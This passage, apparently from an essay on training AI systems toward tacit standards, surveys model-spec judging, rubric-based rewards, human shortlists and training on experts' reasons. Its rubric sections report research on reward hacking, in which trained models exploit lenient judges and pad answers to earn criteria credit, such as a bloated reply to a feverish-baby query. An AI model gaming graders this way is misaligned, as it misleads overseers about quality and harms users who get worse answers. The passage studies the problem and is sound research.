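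Courts limit this kind of surprise through appeals, precedents and records of what the legislators discussed. He and colleagues argue that developers who train models on written principles lack comparable safeguards. When the researchers rewrote ambiguous rules or added instructions on how to interpret them, a panel of models gave more consistent verdicts on 5,000 scenarios from real conversations. But the models may agree on a reading that the rule's author did not intend.

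Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested a much more detailed document, the specification that OpenAI publishes for its models. They gave three leading models the full text and asked whether particular responses complied with it. Any two of the judges agreed about 70 per cent of the time. Their kappa was 0.42, and much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the principles. The scenarios forced a choice between two worthwhile values, so agreement on everyday requests is probably higher. When two judges disagree, one may have misread the specification, or the specification may not settle the case, and OpenAI would have to say which.

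*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes supplementing the principles with cases that people have decided, drawn from many contexts and cultures. Words and examples make up for some of each other's weaknesses. For example, the word "tactful" rules out most of the standards that would fit a handful of good letters, and the letters rule out some misreadings of "tactful". The developer can also hold some cases back and test whether the model decides them as people did. Even a model that matches people on all 100 held-back cases might get 3 per cent of similar cases wrong, since a model with that error rate would pass such a test about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

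Comparing the model's decisions with human ones matters especially for Claude, because Anthropic uses Claude to write training conversations and rank responses using the constitution. If Claude misunderstood tact, it could put the same mistake into the training data for later models.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric gives the judge more specific questions to answer, and developers can use the answers directly as a reward. Gunjal and colleagues reported one of the main successes of this approach. A language model, guided by a reference answer, wrote a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question. The researchers then trained two versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to meet the rubrics, one for medicine and one for science. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the medical version scored up to 31 per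 cent higher than a model trained on a judge's direct ratings from 1 to 10.

Separate rubrics for each question worked better than one general list of criteria. Results were best when the judge read the rubric and gave a single overall rating instead of adding up weighted scores. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so a model trained on rubrics might do well on it without giving better answers. However, the science version also beat its counterpart trained on direct ratings, by up to 7 per cent, on a multiple-choice test where each question has one correct answer.

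In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues looked at what else such training changes. They trained a similar model on medical questions, using a judge that applied the criteria fairly accurately. Three stronger models then compared its answers with those of the untrained model. With the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but without them they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored about 1 point higher for completeness, but 2.9 points lower for conciseness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

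The rubrics help explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6 per cent depended on avoiding faults or on claims being true. It is easy to list what an answer should mention, but much harder to list every way it could be bloated, misleading or slightly false. A model that keeps adding relevant-sounding material will gain points for much of it and lose few.

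Training can also teach a model to exploit the judge's mistakes. With the weaker judge GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39 per cent of the medical criteria that the trained model had newly earned credit for, and this share rose to 65 per cent during training. With the better judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The weaker judge often gave full credit when an answer met only half of a criterion or merely mentioned the right topic.

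*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar problem in how the scores are added up, after training Qwen3-4B, another small model, on medical rubrics. The model's score on detailed HealthBench criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, and that the training did not use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the words "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text.

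When a rubric uses a weighted sum, a model can make up for missing the most important point by adding easier ones. On the editor's rubric, a short paragraph with its main claim first and its facts wrong would score 5 out of 10, but it would score 0 if the criteria formed a group that earned all 10 points or nothing. In the paper, grouping the medical criteria this way, without changing their wording, recovered a third of the loss. The full method also gives each group a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. The full method raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

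All-or-nothing groups create a different problem for training. If a model almost never keeps the facts, it gains almost nothing from learning to be brief, because the group will almost always fail anyway. The model could learn one thing at a time under the additive rubric.

The damage varied by field. When two judge models compared writing without a rubric, they preferred the trained model's work almost every time. A rubric may therefore help with writing even though it leaves out part of what makes writing good. But the judges were language models, and they may favor the same features that the rubrics reward. Language models also compared the trained and untrained models in medicine, though Mahmoud and colleagues had checked their judges' verdicts on individual criteria against those of human experts.

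The criteria that physicians wrote for HealthBench suggest that much of what went wrong in medicine was not tacit. The physicians had already stated that a referral must be easy to find, but the rubrics used for training did not enforce this. A developer who notices such a fault can add a criterion and train again. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method that repairs faulty rubrics before training starts, while *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits some criteria at random at each training step to make the criteria harder to exploit. Missing criteria are harder to detect. Aich and colleagues found that deleting criteria from good rubrics barely changed how essential their simulated experts considered the rest.

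### Stated conditions and a human judge

A developer can also use the written part of a standard only to reject work. Keeping the facts and staying under 120 words may be necessary conditions for the editor, but a paragraph that meets both may still be dull. A program or a judge model removes the drafts that fail, and the editor chooses among the rest. In choosing, the editor applies the unwritten part of the standard, which the machine never receives.

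The earlier example of 1,000 drafts and a checklist shows how useful a little human judgment can be. The draft with the highest checklist score had an average quality of 2.27, while a perfect judge who read every draft would get 3.24. If the editor is a perfect judge but reads only the ten drafts with the highest scores, the chosen draft has an expected quality of about 3.0. The editor would also reject a draft made of phrases lifted from the checklist. With 10,000 drafts, however, there would be about ten such drafts, enough to fill the editor's shortlist.

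People can read ten drafts more easily than they can supervise training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, each training run used 300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 responses to each prompt, for a total of 153,600 responses. A person who spent a minute on each would need 2,560 hours. Developers therefore often want the machine to do some of the remaining judging too.

### Training on experts' reasons

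Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, tried to do this for fiction by recording why experts make their judgments. Their team had first used a rubric with six main qualities, each split into smaller ones. The rubric failed because annotators who thought a paragraph did not work as a whole could not assign the fault to any one quality.

Zou and Xu then recorded conversations in which a questioner pressed an expert to explain judgments about stories. A typical explanation started with a first impression, brought in a further consideration and ended with a different choice. They used about 100 of these explanations to train a version of Qwen2.5-7B. They tested it on 20 pairs of options for what should happen in a story and 20 factual pairs, each with one better option. They calculated from the model's probabilities how much more strongly the context pointed to the better option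 than to the worse one, before and after training.

After five passes through the training data, the average for the literary pairs had risen from 14.37 to 23.94, while the average for the factual pairs had not changed significantly. The table shows the change for the literary pairs at each stage that Zou and Xu tested. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the training had no effect.

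| Passes through the data | Average gain on literary pairs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.54 | 0.273 |
| 3 | 4.12 | 0.226 |
| 4 | 7.87 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 9.58 | 0.041 |
| 6 | 8.41 | 0.095 |
| 8 | 9.57 | 0.077 |
| 12 | 11.71 | 0.062 |

Zou and Xu chose the fifth pass as their main result after seeing these figures. If the seven tests were independent, at least one would have a p-value of 0.041 or less about a quarter of the time by chance. The tests come from the same training run, so they are not independent and the true probability is lower. But with only 20 pairs, the result is suggestive at best.

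Nobody evaluated stories written by the trained model. Zou and Xu argue that this is unnecessary because a language model uses the same probabilities to judge text and to write it, so improving one should improve the other. However, the trained model gave real passages of published fiction lower probabilities than the original model did, so by the same argument it had become less likely to write them. Zou and Xu attribute this to a general narrowing of the model's probabilities, since factual passages also became less likely. If they are right, better judgments between pairs are poor evidence of better writing.

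They also left out what they call "pure sensory intuition", such as the feeling that a sentence doesn't read right, because experts can't turn it into reasons that a model could reuse. This intuition seems the part most likely to be tacit. The method might still be useful for drawing out reasons that experts would otherwise have left unsaid.

### Choosing the judges

One objection to all of these methods is that they only move the need to specify the goal somewhere else. When a system learns from choices, its standard depends on who made them and which drafts they compared. When it learns from a word such as "tactful", the standard depends on the meaning the model has learned for that word. With a rubric, it depends on who wrote the criteria and who applies them, and with a shortlist, on who makes the final choice. A developer who hires tabloid editors will get a different writing system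 from one who hires poets, even if neither group writes down anything about style.

People also pass on crafts this way. An apprentice editor picks up a standard by working for an editor who may never have stated it. The choice of editor largely determines what the apprentice will learn, but the apprentice can still learn it without anyone specifying the goal. So the objection doesn't show that a machine needs a complete statement of a goal to learn it.

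Human apprenticeship includes checks that a training run can lack. Apprentices later work with other editors, who notice if they have picked up only the master's mannerisms. Apprentices also rarely make 150,000 attempts to find out what one judge will reward. A developer could provide a similar check by asking editors who had no part in the training to judge the system's paragraphs alongside human ones, without telling them which are which.
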